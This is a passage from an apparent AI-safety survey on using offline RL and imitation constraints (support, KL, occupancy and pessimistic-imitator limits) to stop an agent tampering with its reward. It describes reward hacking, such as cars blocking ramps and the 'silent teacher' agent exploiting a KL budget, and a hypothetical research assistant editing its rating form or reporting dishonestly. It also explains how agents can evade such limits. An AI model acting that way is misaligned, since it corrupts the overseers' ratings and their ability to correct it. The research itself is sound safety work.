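Later methods addressed a problem with how earlier ones, such as SPOT (2022), approximated the support. SPOT penalises an action more the rarer it is in the record, even if the action is well within the support. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested SPOT on a small grid where the right move became rarer in the record closer to the goal. SPOT did well where the right move was common, but nearer the goal it got stuck on common bad moves.

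Their alternative, Only Support Constraint (OSC), treats all actions within the support alike. The agent maximises

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + λ × [1 if β(*a*) > ε, otherwise 0].

A sharp boundary requires a good estimate of β, because a small error near ε can add or remove the whole bonus λ. Gao and colleagues estimated β with a diffusion model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise. With an older estimator, OSC did poorly on many tasks. OSC was also sensitive to the threshold ε. If ε was too low, the support included rare actions with unreliable values, and if it was too high, the support could exclude the best actions. Premise 3 therefore matters even in a simulator with plentiful data.

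OSC's limit is also less strict than its name suggests. An agent will still choose a forbidden action if it expects that action to bring over λ more reward than any permitted one. This may be harmless if λ is large compared with the available rewards, but tampering could offer a reward large enough to outweigh λ.

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, showed that support constraints, KL constraints and imitation are points on one scale. In their framework, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

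exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/τ) × β(*a*)^(λ/τ).

If λ is 0, how often an action appears in the record has no effect, as long as it appears at all. If λ equals τ, the formula gives the usual KL-constrained policy. As λ grows, the agent increasingly imitates the most common actions. Suppose the overseer takes one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the rarer action is enough better that its first factor is three times as large. The agent then takes the rarer action 75% of the time when λ is 0, 25% when λ equals τ, and about 4% when λ is twice τ.

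Their algorithm, ACPO, adjusts λ during training. In the following table, 100 points on a single record is roughly expert performance, so the totals would normally be at most about 900 and 600.

| Method | Restriction | Nine locomotion records | Six maze records |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | Actions close to recorded ones | 602.0 | 142.8 |
| SPOT | Larger penalty for rarer actions | 773.0 | 359.6 |
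| OSC | Same treatment for all actions in the support | 818.2 | 374.3 |
| ACPO | Adjusts between support, KL and imitation | 802.7 | 432.0 |

Han and colleagues did not compare ACPO with OSC directly, so the small difference on locomotion means little. On the mazes, two methods based on diffusion models scored slightly higher than ACPO, at 450.8 and 444.8. On a newer benchmark of seven tasks, including some from industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare, ACPO scored 512.2 in total and the best competitor scored 448.6. ACPO also did better overall than a version with λ fixed at 0, so a pure support constraint was not the best choice for these tasks.

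ACPO limits the agent's average departure from the record, because a separate limit for every situation would be impractical. This makes it less suitable as a safeguard, since the average can stay small even when the agent departs far from the record in a few situations, as with the chatbot that manipulated only a few of its users.

### Learning from the wrong reward

The recorded rewards were correct in all these experiments. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard records with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards, and trained about 16,000 agents with five offline methods. An ordinary reinforcement learner would learn nothing useful from zeros, and would learn to fail from negated rewards. But on many records, the offline agents still did well at the original task. Some agents trained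 on altered rewards to control the hopping robot did better than agents trained on the true reward, and they kept the robot upright for longer than agents trained by imitation did.

A pessimistic agent judges an action by the worst possibility that the data allow. Suppose a robot's true reward for hopping forward is 0.5 per step, so the negated reward is −0.5, and the worst possible reward is −1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, hopping forever is worth −0.5/0.01 = −50. If the robot falls, the recording stops, so the agent has no data about what comes next. A pessimistic agent assumes −1 per step from then on, for a total of −100. It therefore keeps hopping, even though every hop earns a negative reward.

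Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately solves the following problem, even if nobody programmed the constraint:

maximise the recorded reward, subject to never leaving the states and actions in the data.

This is close to the restriction against tampering, but it applies to the whole sequence of states and actions. An agent that takes only recorded actions can still end up in unrecorded states, for instance because people stopped some recordings early. Imitation failed for this reason in a small grid example with a key to reach and lava to avoid, while a pessimistic agent reached the key with each of the three wrong rewards.

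Besides pessimism, an agent trained on a wrong reward needs two conditions to behave well. The data must cover everything the best policy would do, and any policy that stays within the data and does well by the wrong reward must also be nearly optimal by the true one. Li and colleagues call the second condition positive data bias. An expert's data satisfies it because a policy can't stay within that data for long without acting like the expert. A poor policy's data may also satisfy it if the long recordings are the good ones, as when a robot's recording ends if it falls.

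Some records broke the second condition. Some hopping and walking records came from many different policies, so there were many ways to stay within the data, and agents with wrong rewards generally did worse than those with the true reward. For a simulated running robot, every recording had the same length, whether the robot ran well or badly, and agents with wrong rewards did no better than the record or plain imitation in most cases. When that robot's record mixed expert and mediocre runs, performance fell as the reward became more misleading. Results also depended on the method, and CQL with wrong rewards failed almost completely on the walking robot. Li and colleagues warn that a record can be biased against what its users want, in which case even the right reward would not lead to the right behaviour.

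The researchers also conclude that if every state in the record is safe, and a safe policy exists that stays within it, a pessimistic agent is unlikely to visit an unsafe state, whatever the reward. The people who made the record need not have acted safely, because designers can delete the unsafe parts. In a preliminary test, the researchers deleted every step with a safety cost and ran two ordinary offline methods on the rest. These methods did about as well as the best specialised safety methods, except on one family of tasks, where the agents did not keep safety costs low.

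In the laboratory example, this supports the basic idea of the restriction. If nobody in the record ever edits the rating form, a pessimistic assistant should leave the form alone, even if all the ratings it learned from were wrong. But an overseer who sometimes leaves out failed analyses creates the kind of varied record on which the method failed. The assistant could then stay within the data by reporting honestly or dishonestly, and a misleading reward would lead it to report dishonestly. Deleting the dishonest reports from the record would help only if somebody could identify them.

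### Limiting situations instead of actions

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied agents that do act in their environment and receive a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the true one. In one traffic simulation, the true aim was to shorten everyone's journeys, and the proxy was average speed. Self-driving cars learned to block the motorway's entrance ramps so that traffic already on the motorway moved faster. Human drivers often stop on a ramp but hardly ever stay there indefinitely, so a blocked ramp was much more unusual than the act of stopping that led to it.

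For this reason, Laidlaw and colleagues compare policies by their occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time, discounted towards the future, that it spends in each state taking each action. They require the proxy to have a correlation of *r* with the true reward in the situations that the base policy visits, and make no assumption about how wrong it is elsewhere. Let *g* be the agent's gain over the base policy in proxy reward and *G* its gain in true reward, both in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

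*G* ≥ (*g* − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²))/*r*,

where χ² is the same divergence as in CQL, now between the two occupancy measures. The reasoning is short. The proxy consists of a part that follows the true reward, with weight *r*, and an unrelated part, with weight √(1 − *r*²). A policy can raise the average of the unrelated part by at most √χ², so any further gain in the proxy has to come from the true reward. With *r* = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 if χ² is 1. If χ² is 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement.

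Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no limit on action probabilities can give such a guarantee. In their simulation of a diabetes patient, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. An agent that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the small differences added up and the patient's blood sugar moved far outside the healthy range.

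In the case closest to tampering, a robot waters tomatoes on a small grid. If it stands in a sprinkler, all the tomatoes appear to be watered, and it gets the same proxy reward as if they were. The following table gives the true reward (higher is better) in four environments for the best version of each kind of penalty.

| Environment | Proxy alone | Base policy | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy |
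|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Both penalties prevented the worst results, but the occupancy penalty usually allowed a much larger improvement on the base policy. On the tomato grid, it did slightly better than training on the true reward, which scored 8.54. However, the occupancy penalty is harder to compute. A program can calculate the difference between two sets of action probabilities directly, but it has to estimate the difference in occupancy by training another network to tell the two policies apart.

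The χ² divergence was often better than KL because it penalises rare situations more heavily. In the earlier comparison of limits on editing the rating form, the matching χ² limit would be 99, which lets the assistant edit the form with a probability of about 0.03. That is much safer than the KL limit, which allowed about 0.46, but still far too high for an action that might end oversight.

Limits on actions and on occupancy are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but they differ for an agent that works over many steps, like the research assistant. Each step that made its numbers harder to check was ordinary, but the overseer would hardly ever have worked in a laboratory where checking one number takes an hour. A limit on occupancy could therefore stop harmless steps from adding up to a harmful plan, but only if the description of the state includes how hard the numbers are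 to check and whether the overseer still checks them. A change in the overseer's beliefs would be harder to include, because the agent's sensors do not record it.

### How far the results carry over to tampering

None of these benchmarks contains an overseer whom the agent could manipulate. A simulated robot moves the same way no matter who or what applies the forces, or why. Premise 2, that an action stays harmless when the agent chooses it for its own purposes, is therefore true by construction, so results on these tasks are not evidence for or against it.

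The scores also depend on information that would be missing in practice. Each experimenter knew the true reward, and several used it to choose between versions of their method. Singh and colleagues tuned the methods for the first maze by running them there, and picked the best stage of training for the walking robot in the same way. Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. The laboratory has only the ratings, and if it used them to choose the strength of the restriction, it would tend to choose a setting weak enough to allow tampering.

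A more basic difference is that offline methods can relax their restriction as the agent becomes more accurate, while a restriction against tampering has to stay in force. Offline methods restrict the agent because its value estimates are unreliable. Kumar and colleagues note that with unlimited data, an extremely small penalty is enough. In ACPO, λ often rises early in training and then falls, which Han and colleagues attribute to better value estimates. But better estimates don't remove the danger of tampering, since an agent with perfect estimates would predict exactly how much reward it could get by editing the rating form. Benchmarks that rank methods by reward give designers no reason to keep a restriction against tampering.

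Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish the problem in offline learning, which is gaps in the data, from reward hacking, which comes from a wrong reward. They suggest that offline methods might prevent reward hacking, but leave the question to future work. The wrong-reward experiments come closest to testing this, though their false rewards were fixed labels that the agent could not influence.

Those experiments suggest a practical test. Li and colleagues propose training agents on zero, random and negated rewards to measure how much of their good behaviour comes from the record alone. A laboratory could do the same with its overseer's record before trusting the restriction. If an assistant trained on negated ratings still wrote honest reports, the record would probably leave little room for dishonest ones. A reward that specifically favours misleading the overseer would make the test more demanding,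 since that is the error a tampering agent would exploit. Someone other than the deceived overseer would have to judge the results.

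## How the restriction fails in unfamiliar situations

Offline experiments use records of what people or programs have already done, but a deployed agent will meet situations that no record covers. In those situations, the restriction relies on a learned model of the overseer, and premise 3 requires this model to be right about what the overseer might do in every situation where the agent acts. Small mistakes threaten this premise because they can take the agent into situations where the model is poor. Reward maximisation is a more serious threat because the agent can gain reward by seeking out situations where the model is wrong.

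### How small mistakes lead to unfamiliar situations

The simplest way to model an overseer is behaviour cloning, which trains a program to predict the overseer's action in each recorded situation. Suppose the clone is wrong in a fraction ε of the situations that the overseer gets into. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that the clone can make on the order of *T*²ε mistakes over *T* steps, compared with *T*ε if its error rate stayed at ε. After one mistake, the clone may be in a situation that the overseer never faced, where its predictions are poor, so it may keep making mistakes until the task ends.

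Ross and colleagues cite a case in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. When given the correct previous item, it makes one mistake in every 1,000 predictions. In use, it has only its own previous answer to go on, so a mistake tends to persist. Over 100 items, it makes about 4.7 mistakes on average, compared with the 0.1 expected from its error rate in training. In the laboratory, the research assistant might overwrite a data file that the overseer would have kept, and every later week would then start from a folder unlike any in the record.

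The damage grows more slowly if the overseer could recover from the mistakes. Let *u* be the most damage one wrong action can do if the overseer acts from then on. A clone that is wrong in a fraction ε of the situations *it* gets into does at most *uT*ε extra damage. To train such a clone, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, which lets the clone act, asks the overseer what they would have done in each situation it reached, and retrains the clone on the answers. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard remedy. Its drawback as a protection against tampering is that the agent has to reach a situation before the overseer can advise on it, and in a corrupt state the advice is no longer reliable.

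For years, theorists regarded the factor of *T*² as the price of learning from a fixed record. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the dependence on length can disappear if training penalises the clone by ln(1/*p*) for each recorded action, where *p* is the probability that the clone gave to it. Language models learn to predict text with the same penalty. Suppose that the overseer always does the same thing in the same situation, that the total reward in an episode is between 0 and *R*, and that one of *M* candidate policies matches the overseer exactly. After *n* recorded episodes, the clone's expected reward falls short of the overseer's by at most

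8*R* × ln(2*M*/δ)/*n*

with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 episodes keep the shortfall to 10% of *R*, whether an episode has ten steps or ten thousand.

The proof counts episodes instead of steps. The clone and the overseer would visit the same situations until the clone first departs from what the overseer would do, so the chance of a departure is the same whichever of them is acting. A departure can add at most *R* to the clone's shortfall. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task, which is consistent with the theory.

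An overseer whose behaviour varies is harder to copy. The bound then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*n*, and if each step can bring a reward of up to 1, the number of episodes needed can grow with the square of episode length. The laboratory's overseer varies in this way, since they write up a failed analysis differently on different occasions.

Foster and colleagues also assume that one candidate matches the overseer exactly, which is unlikely for a real person. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. Even if some candidate comes very close to the overseer, standard training may pick one whose error is larger by a factor proportional to the text's length. Any training method that adds up a separate penalty for each token has this problem. Better methods exist in principle, but under a standard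 assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can come close to eliminating this growth in error, even for a simple class of models.

The problem is worse for robots, because their actions are continuous quantities such as forces. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a simple imitator's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a physical system that corrects small disturbances by itself. This can happen because the same record can fit two systems that need different corrections, and an imitator that copies the record closely will destabilise one of them. The result covers offline reinforcement learning as well as cloning. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually worked better than every learned policy.

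Ways around this result include committing to several actions at a time, choosing actions with a diffusion model, and collecting more varied demonstrations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that compounding errors seem milder when actions are discrete. A research assistant that types words and commands is closer to this discrete case.

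These bounds limit the harm from a clone that acts on its own, largely by showing that it seldom leaves the overseer's path. They guarantee much less for an agent that leaves the path whenever doing so serves its goal. Suppose the clone goes badly wrong in one week out of 1,000. With a ratio cap of *q* = 0.01 on whole weeks, an agent based on that clone could go wrong in the same way in one week out of ten.

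### Why ordinary tests can miss the errors

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, measured offline agents' errors by comparing their actions with those of an expert policy. They did this in the situations used for training, in held-out situations from the same record, and in situations the agents reached themselves. They then let the agents continue learning by acting in six simulated tasks, including maze navigation and opening a door with a robot hand. In many of the tasks, this reduced the agents' errors in the situations they reached themselves but hardly changed their errors on the record. Errors in the situations the agents reached were also the best predictor of performance.

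This suggests that the agents had already learned most of what they could about familiar situations, and that unfamiliar ones were limiting their performance. It also casts doubt on testing premise 3 by checking the model of the overseer on weeks left out of its training data, because those weeks still come from the overseer's own work. The model could predict them very well and still be badly wrong about the weeks that the assistant creates.

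One remedy is to collect a broader record. Park and colleagues found that agents generally did better when the demonstrators' actions contained more random noise, because the data then covered more situations, even though the actions were worse. But in a safeguard, the noise would also add bad actions to the record of what the overseer might do. Another remedy is to adjust each action, as the agent acts, in the direction that the agent expects to bring more reward. This improved results on many tasks, but it also moves the agent away from recorded behaviour in situations where nobody has checked its reward estimates.

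More demonstrations may not be enough either. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) compared clones with an agent that uses learned models of the world and the reward to plan its recovery from mistakes. On a dozen tasks in which robots handle objects, the clones did worse even with five to ten times as many demonstrations. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success when a robot acts, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover what the robot encounters. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) considers an even harder case, in which the environment may change arbitrarily after training, and obtains its guarantees by letting the learner abstain.

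### When the model is too confident

A model that is wrong in an unfamiliar situation would do less damage if it gave some sign of being unsure. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that common models are instead most confident where they have the least evidence. The researchers trained neural networks to estimate an expert's average action in each situation and the variance of the expert's actions around that average. The estimated variance should be large where there are no demonstrations, since the expert might do almost anything there, but it collapsed to nearly zero.

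This makes a KL penalty misleading. If the agent and the model have the same standard deviation σ, the agent's KL divergence from the model is

(difference between their average actions)²/(2σ²).

A difference of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.5 nats when σ is 0.5, but 50 nats when σ is 0.05. If σ is small in an unfamiliar situation, the penalty can therefore force the agent to copy an action that is only the network's guess.

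Rudner and colleagues tested the effect on a simulated robot hand that had to unlatch and open a door. Every version of the model had the same average actions, which opened the door about 80% of the time on their own. Only the variance differed. With variances from neural networks, the trained agent succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse, even with ensembles, which use disagreement between several networks as a sign of uncertainty. With a Gaussian process, a statistical method that becomes less certain further from the data, the agent succeeded nearly every time. Setting a minimum variance did not solve the problem.

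The experiment measured how well agents learned, not how safely they behaved. The Gaussian process has a serious disadvantage as a safeguard because its uncertainty weakens the penalty wherever demonstrations are missing, which encourages the agent to explore there. A model with accurate uncertainty may therefore let the agent do almost anything in those situations, whereas an overconfident model ties it to an arbitrary action.

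### Closeness to the model and closeness to the overseer

Cohen and colleagues show how a reward maximiser could use that uncertainty. They begin with the fact that, under KL divergence, the agent and the overseer can both be close to the model while the agent is infinitely far from the overseer. Distances on a map don't work this way, since two towns that are both close to a third must be fairly close to each other.

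Suppose the overseer never edits the rating form, but the model gives this action a probability of 0.001 because it is based on only a limited number of weeks of data. The agent edits the form every other week.

| Comparison | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Overseer from model | 0.001 nats |
| Agent from model | 2.8 nats |
| Agent from overseer | infinite |

A budget of 3 nats measured from the model permits this agent, but no budget measured from the overseer would. In Cohen and colleagues' example, the agent copies the model, so its divergence from the model is zero, but it still sometimes does things the overseer never does.

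Training gives little protection because it reduces the divergence in the first row of the table. The model is penalised heavily for giving a low probability to an action the overseer took, but hardly at all for giving a small probability to an action the overseer never takes.

More data reduces that probability, but slowly. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a simple Bayesian estimate, the chance of an edit is 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* weeks without one. An agent that edits the form every week would then need a budget of about 4.6 nats after 100 weeks and 9.2 nats after 10,000. This assumes that next week resembles the recorded weeks. If it doesn't, the record may provide even less protection.

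### The one-off cost of switching to reward-seeking

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every pattern of behaviour a computer program could produce. The imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which initially gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each additional bit of length. It then updates the weights using the overseer's recorded actions and predicts with a weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

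The theorem applies when something happens for the first time, such as the rating script moving to a new computer. Call this event *E*. Also let *K*(*x*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes or recognises *x*. The theorem depends on the quantity

Δ = *K*(*U*) + *K*(*E*) + *K*(*g*) + *d*.

Here *U* is the goal, which has a very short program if it is just the sum of all rewards. The number *g* encodes the reward a policy must reach, and *d* is a small constant for the code that searches for such a policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that after *E*, some policy reaches the chosen reward, which can be almost the maximum, and diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits over the rest of the agent's lifetime.

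1. Take a program that searches for a policy with the chosen amount of reward and then follows it. This program can be short, because it contains a description of the goal and not a list of actions.
2. For every program that might describe the overseer, construct a second one that behaves identically until *E* happens and then switches to the reward-seeking policy. The switching program is at most Δ bits longer, so its initial weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the original.
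3. Until *E*, each switching program has made exactly the same predictions as its original. No amount of data from before *E* can change their relative weights, so the switching programs together still hold at least 2^−Δ of the total.
4. After *E*, the imitator therefore gives every sequence of reward-seeking actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The divergence can never exceed Δ bits, however long the agent continues.

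Suppose Δ is 20 bits. The switching programs then have a weight of about one in a million, and a budget of 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9 nats, is enough for the agent to seek reward for its whole lifetime. To see where the budget is used, suppose also that all the other programs together give each reward-seeking action a probability of 1%.

| Action after the event | Imitator's probability for it | Cost in nats | Total so far |
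|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 4.60 | 9.20 |
| 3 | 1.9% | 3.94 | 13.15 |
| 4 | 49% | 0.71 | 13.85 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.01 | 13.86 |

By the fifth action, the agent's own behaviour is strong evidence for the switching programs, so the imitator predicts more of the same and continuing adds almost nothing to the agent's divergence from it. Averaged over a million actions, the divergence would be about 0.00001 nats per action. The agent can also behave normally for years and save its allowed divergence for when the event happens.

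The theorem proves that the budget would not rule out such a policy, even if the people in the training data would never behave that way. It does not prove that an agent would find one. This is dangerous only if the highest rewards require tampering, which Cohen and colleagues consider plausible for an agent that can take control of its own reward. They conclude that only a fairly tight limit on the lifetime total would help. Spread evenly over 500 weeks, 13.9 nats would be about 0.03 nats a week.

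Replacing the fixed budget with a penalty leaves the same weakness, because the agent is penalized only once for switching but can keep collecting the extra reward. For example, suppose that editing the form raises the weekly rating from 7 to 10 and that the designers subtract one point of reward per nat. The assistant loses 13.9 points by switching and recovers them in five weeks. If the designers subtract ten points per nat, recovery takes 47 weeks.

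The choice of formula matters here too. Suppose the imitator gives the whole reward-seeking policy a probability of 2^−20. A lifetime KL budget of 4.6 nats would let the agent switch to that policy with a probability of about 38%. The matching ratio cap, *q* = 0.01, would limit this probability to about 1 in 10,000 if it applied to the agent's whole life. The same cap applied to each action separately would allow the entire sequence in the table, because the imitator gives every action in it a probability of at least 1%.

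### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of training data does not appear in the bound or its proof. More data can help only by making unprecedented events harder to describe. If the agent has already seen every simple kind of event, the next new one will need a longer description, which increases *K*(*E*) and therefore the penalty for switching.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The proof uses events of the form "it is now step *N*". Most large numbers take many digits to write down, but some, such as 10 to the power of 1,000, have very short descriptions. However long the agent has been running, it has yet to reach some numbers of this kind.

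Complexity eventually grows more slowly than even the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of records. If it grew as log₂(log₂ *n*) with *n* records, going from a million records to a trillion would add one bit and raise the safe budget by only 0.7 nats.

This comparison illustrates the growth rate but does not predict what will happen with any actual dataset, because the theorem describes only the long run. Cohen and colleagues give self-driving cars as a practical parallel, since unprecedented road conditions keep occurring despite enormous datasets. They also suggest comparing the simplest new event in your life last month with the simplest new event in your second month of life.

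The proof's weak point is that it relies on an imitator that gives non-negligible weight to the possibility that a careful overseer will begin to seek reward as soon as the step counter reaches a round number. A model with better background knowledge of people would give this much less weight, which would increase the penalty for switching. But people do change their behaviour in new circumstances, for example after a promotion or when a supervisor leaves, and a model that ruled out such changes would sometimes be wrong about the overseer. The proof is therefore more convincing for new events that could plausibly change someone's conduct than for an arbitrary step count.

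### The silent teacher

To see whether a real model has a similar weakness, Cohen and colleagues tested the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A separate program rated how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

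Mixtral also served as the base policy for the teacher. The agent could adjust Mixtral's probabilities for the teacher's words, as long as its total KL divergence over the whole conversation stayed within a limit of 10 or 20 nats. The researchers trained three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it learned to get much less reward than the others.

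The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing, although a reward for happy students might be expected to produce a warm or entertaining teacher. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Empty exchanges use very few tokens, so the agent could fit many into one conversation and collect 0.5 for each. It also switched from double to single spacing to make room for more.

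The agents used most of their budget on the first few empty replies. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used little of the budget. The 20-bit example shows the same pattern. A budget of 10 nats was too small for single spacing or for guaranteeing silence every time, but the agents with that budget still used almost all of it to move in that direction.

The researchers then had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of conversations and judge which teacher was better and which was more complex or unpredictable. The table shows how often GPT-3.5-turbo picked the agent with more freedom to optimise.

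| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Each increase in the budget therefore raised the measured reward but made the teacher's behavior worse and simpler. Although the judge was a fairly weak language model, the differences are large, and rating a teacher who never speaks as bad doesn't require subtle judgment.

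The researchers also continued training with conversations of 512 tokens and the same total budgets. The teacher gave empty replies about as often as before with 10 nats and more often with 20, even though the average divergence per token had halved. Twenty nats over 512 tokens is the same average as ten nats over 256, but the agent with the larger total was much freer to abandon normal conversation. Once the agent has used the divergence needed to switch, a longer conversation gives it more time to benefit.

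Cohen and colleagues argue that the agents had probably moved further from human teachers than from Mixtral. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and they doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, this is a practical example of how an agent can stay close to a model without staying as close to the overseer. Their guess is reasonable, but they did not measure how often human teachers in the training data behave this way.

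### How far the experiment supports the theory

The experiment supports part of the argument. Mixtral gave some probability to silence, a simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show, and training on reward amplified it. But Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not directly confirm the theorem, because Mixtral and the training process were both too weak. In the theorem, the reward-seeking policy is easy to describe because it maximises reward, whereas silence is easy to describe for a different reason and happened to earn a high reward. The experiment also included nothing that corresponds to the unprecedented event.

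The theorem's imitator is also unrealistic. Solomonoff induction requires unlimited computation, and no language model considers every possible program. Cohen and colleagues defend Solomonoff induction as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and argue that its failure should make people wary as real systems become more careful. Their argument is a good reason to look for the failure in practice, but it is little help in estimating how many bits a switch would take in any particular trained model.

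Outcomes are often easier to judge than methods. A person can recognise a won chess game, a safe journey or a cure for malaria without being able to predict the steps that a highly capable agent would take. This is a reply to the objection that anyone who can predict rewards in a new situation can perhaps predict normal behaviour there too. If the reply is right, useful evidence about what the overseer would do will run out sooner than useful evidence about reward, and the agent will be under the most pressure to depart from normal behaviour where evidence about the overseer is weakest.

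Another response is based on the similarity between the silent teacher and adversarial examples in image recognition. In both cases, a search for a high score finds a flaw within a small permitted distance. Checking images at several scales can help against adversarial examples, so perhaps designers should check text both token by token and in summary. A summary that read "The teacher said nothing all lesson" would look odd even if each empty reply looked likely.

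This is promising only if a separate model assigns probabilities to the summaries. If the same model supplies both sets of probabilities, a policy that stays within a total budget for the full text also stays within it for the summaries, because merging outcomes never increases the divergence. A second model, trained on summaries of real lessons, might have learned that silent teachers are extremely rare. It would still have the problem of unprecedented events, but its mistakes may be easier for people to notice in summaries.

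In the final version of their paper, published in 2025, Cohen and colleagues wrote that the systems of the time were too weak to show the theorised failure precisely. Models have since become far more capable, which could make the failure less likely or more likely. A better model of human conversation should give prolonged silence a lower probability at the start, which would increase the penalty for switching to it. But it should also recognise a new pattern after fewer examples, which would reduce the penalty for continuing the silence. Stronger training would also be more likely to find whatever behaviour gets the highest reward.

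The experiment covers only one base model, so its exact figures should not be applied to current systems. Repeating it would not be difficult, since each full run, including the longer conversations, took about 90 hours on two graphics processors. A more informative version would introduce a situation missing from the demonstrations and compare the agent with people in the same situation. That would measure the agent's distance from the overseer directly, which neither the KL budget nor the original experiment did.

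## Stopping or asking for help when the overseer's choice is uncertain

In an unfamiliar situation, an agent can exploit any small probability that its model of the overseer assigns to an action the overseer would never take. One fix is for the agent to keep several models and take an action only to the extent that every credible model allows it. When the models disagree, the agent stops or asks the overseer to choose. In a simple form of this rule, Kosoy's delegating agent acts alone only if every remaining hypothesis assigns the action a probability above zero. Later methods also use the size of each probability, so they can limit how often the agent takes an action as well as whether it may take it at all.

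### The lowest credible probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) defines an imitator designed to underestimate how likely the overseer is to take each action. The imitator starts with a weighted list of models of the overseer and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the overseer choose an action.

1. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
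2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the probability left over, it asks the overseer and carries out the overseer's choice.

For example, if four models have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and α is 0.1, the imitator keeps the first three and drops the fourth, which would need a weight of at least 0.1. With a smaller α, the imitator keeps more models and is more cautious.

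Suppose the laboratory has moved the rating script to a new computer, where it stops with an error. The research assistant could restore the script from a backup (action Y), leave it alone and mention the error in the report (Z), or rewrite it (X). Three models of the overseer are still credible.

| | Y: restore | Z: leave alone | X: rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Second model | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
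| Third model | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Lowest | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Equal average | 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.7, so the assistant asks for help with probability 0.3 and never rewrites the script. If the third model is the true one, the overseer responds by restoring the script 70% of the time and leaving it alone 30% of the time. The assistant or the overseer therefore restores the script with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.81, compared with 0.7 if the overseer had acted alone, and neither of them rewrites it.

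An ordinary Bayesian imitator that gave the three models equal weight would use their average, 0.117. A reward maximiser could then rewrite the script every time with a KL divergence of ln(1/0.117), or about 2.15 nats. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose limiting the agent's KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator instead. The next table compares the divergence, in nats, of an agent that always takes the same action.

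| The agent always takes | From the average | From the pessimistic imitator | From the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y: restore | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Z: leave alone | 1.70 | 2.30 | 1.20 |
| X: rewrite | 2.15 | infinite | infinite |

If the true model of the overseer is among those kept, the pessimistic imitator's probability for an action, which is the lowest that any of those models assigns, can't exceed the overseer's own. Dividing the agent's probability by the imitator's therefore gives a ratio at least as large as dividing by the overseer's. So any policy within a given budget of the pessimistic imitator is also within that budget of the overseer, and the same reasoning applies to a cap on the ratio.

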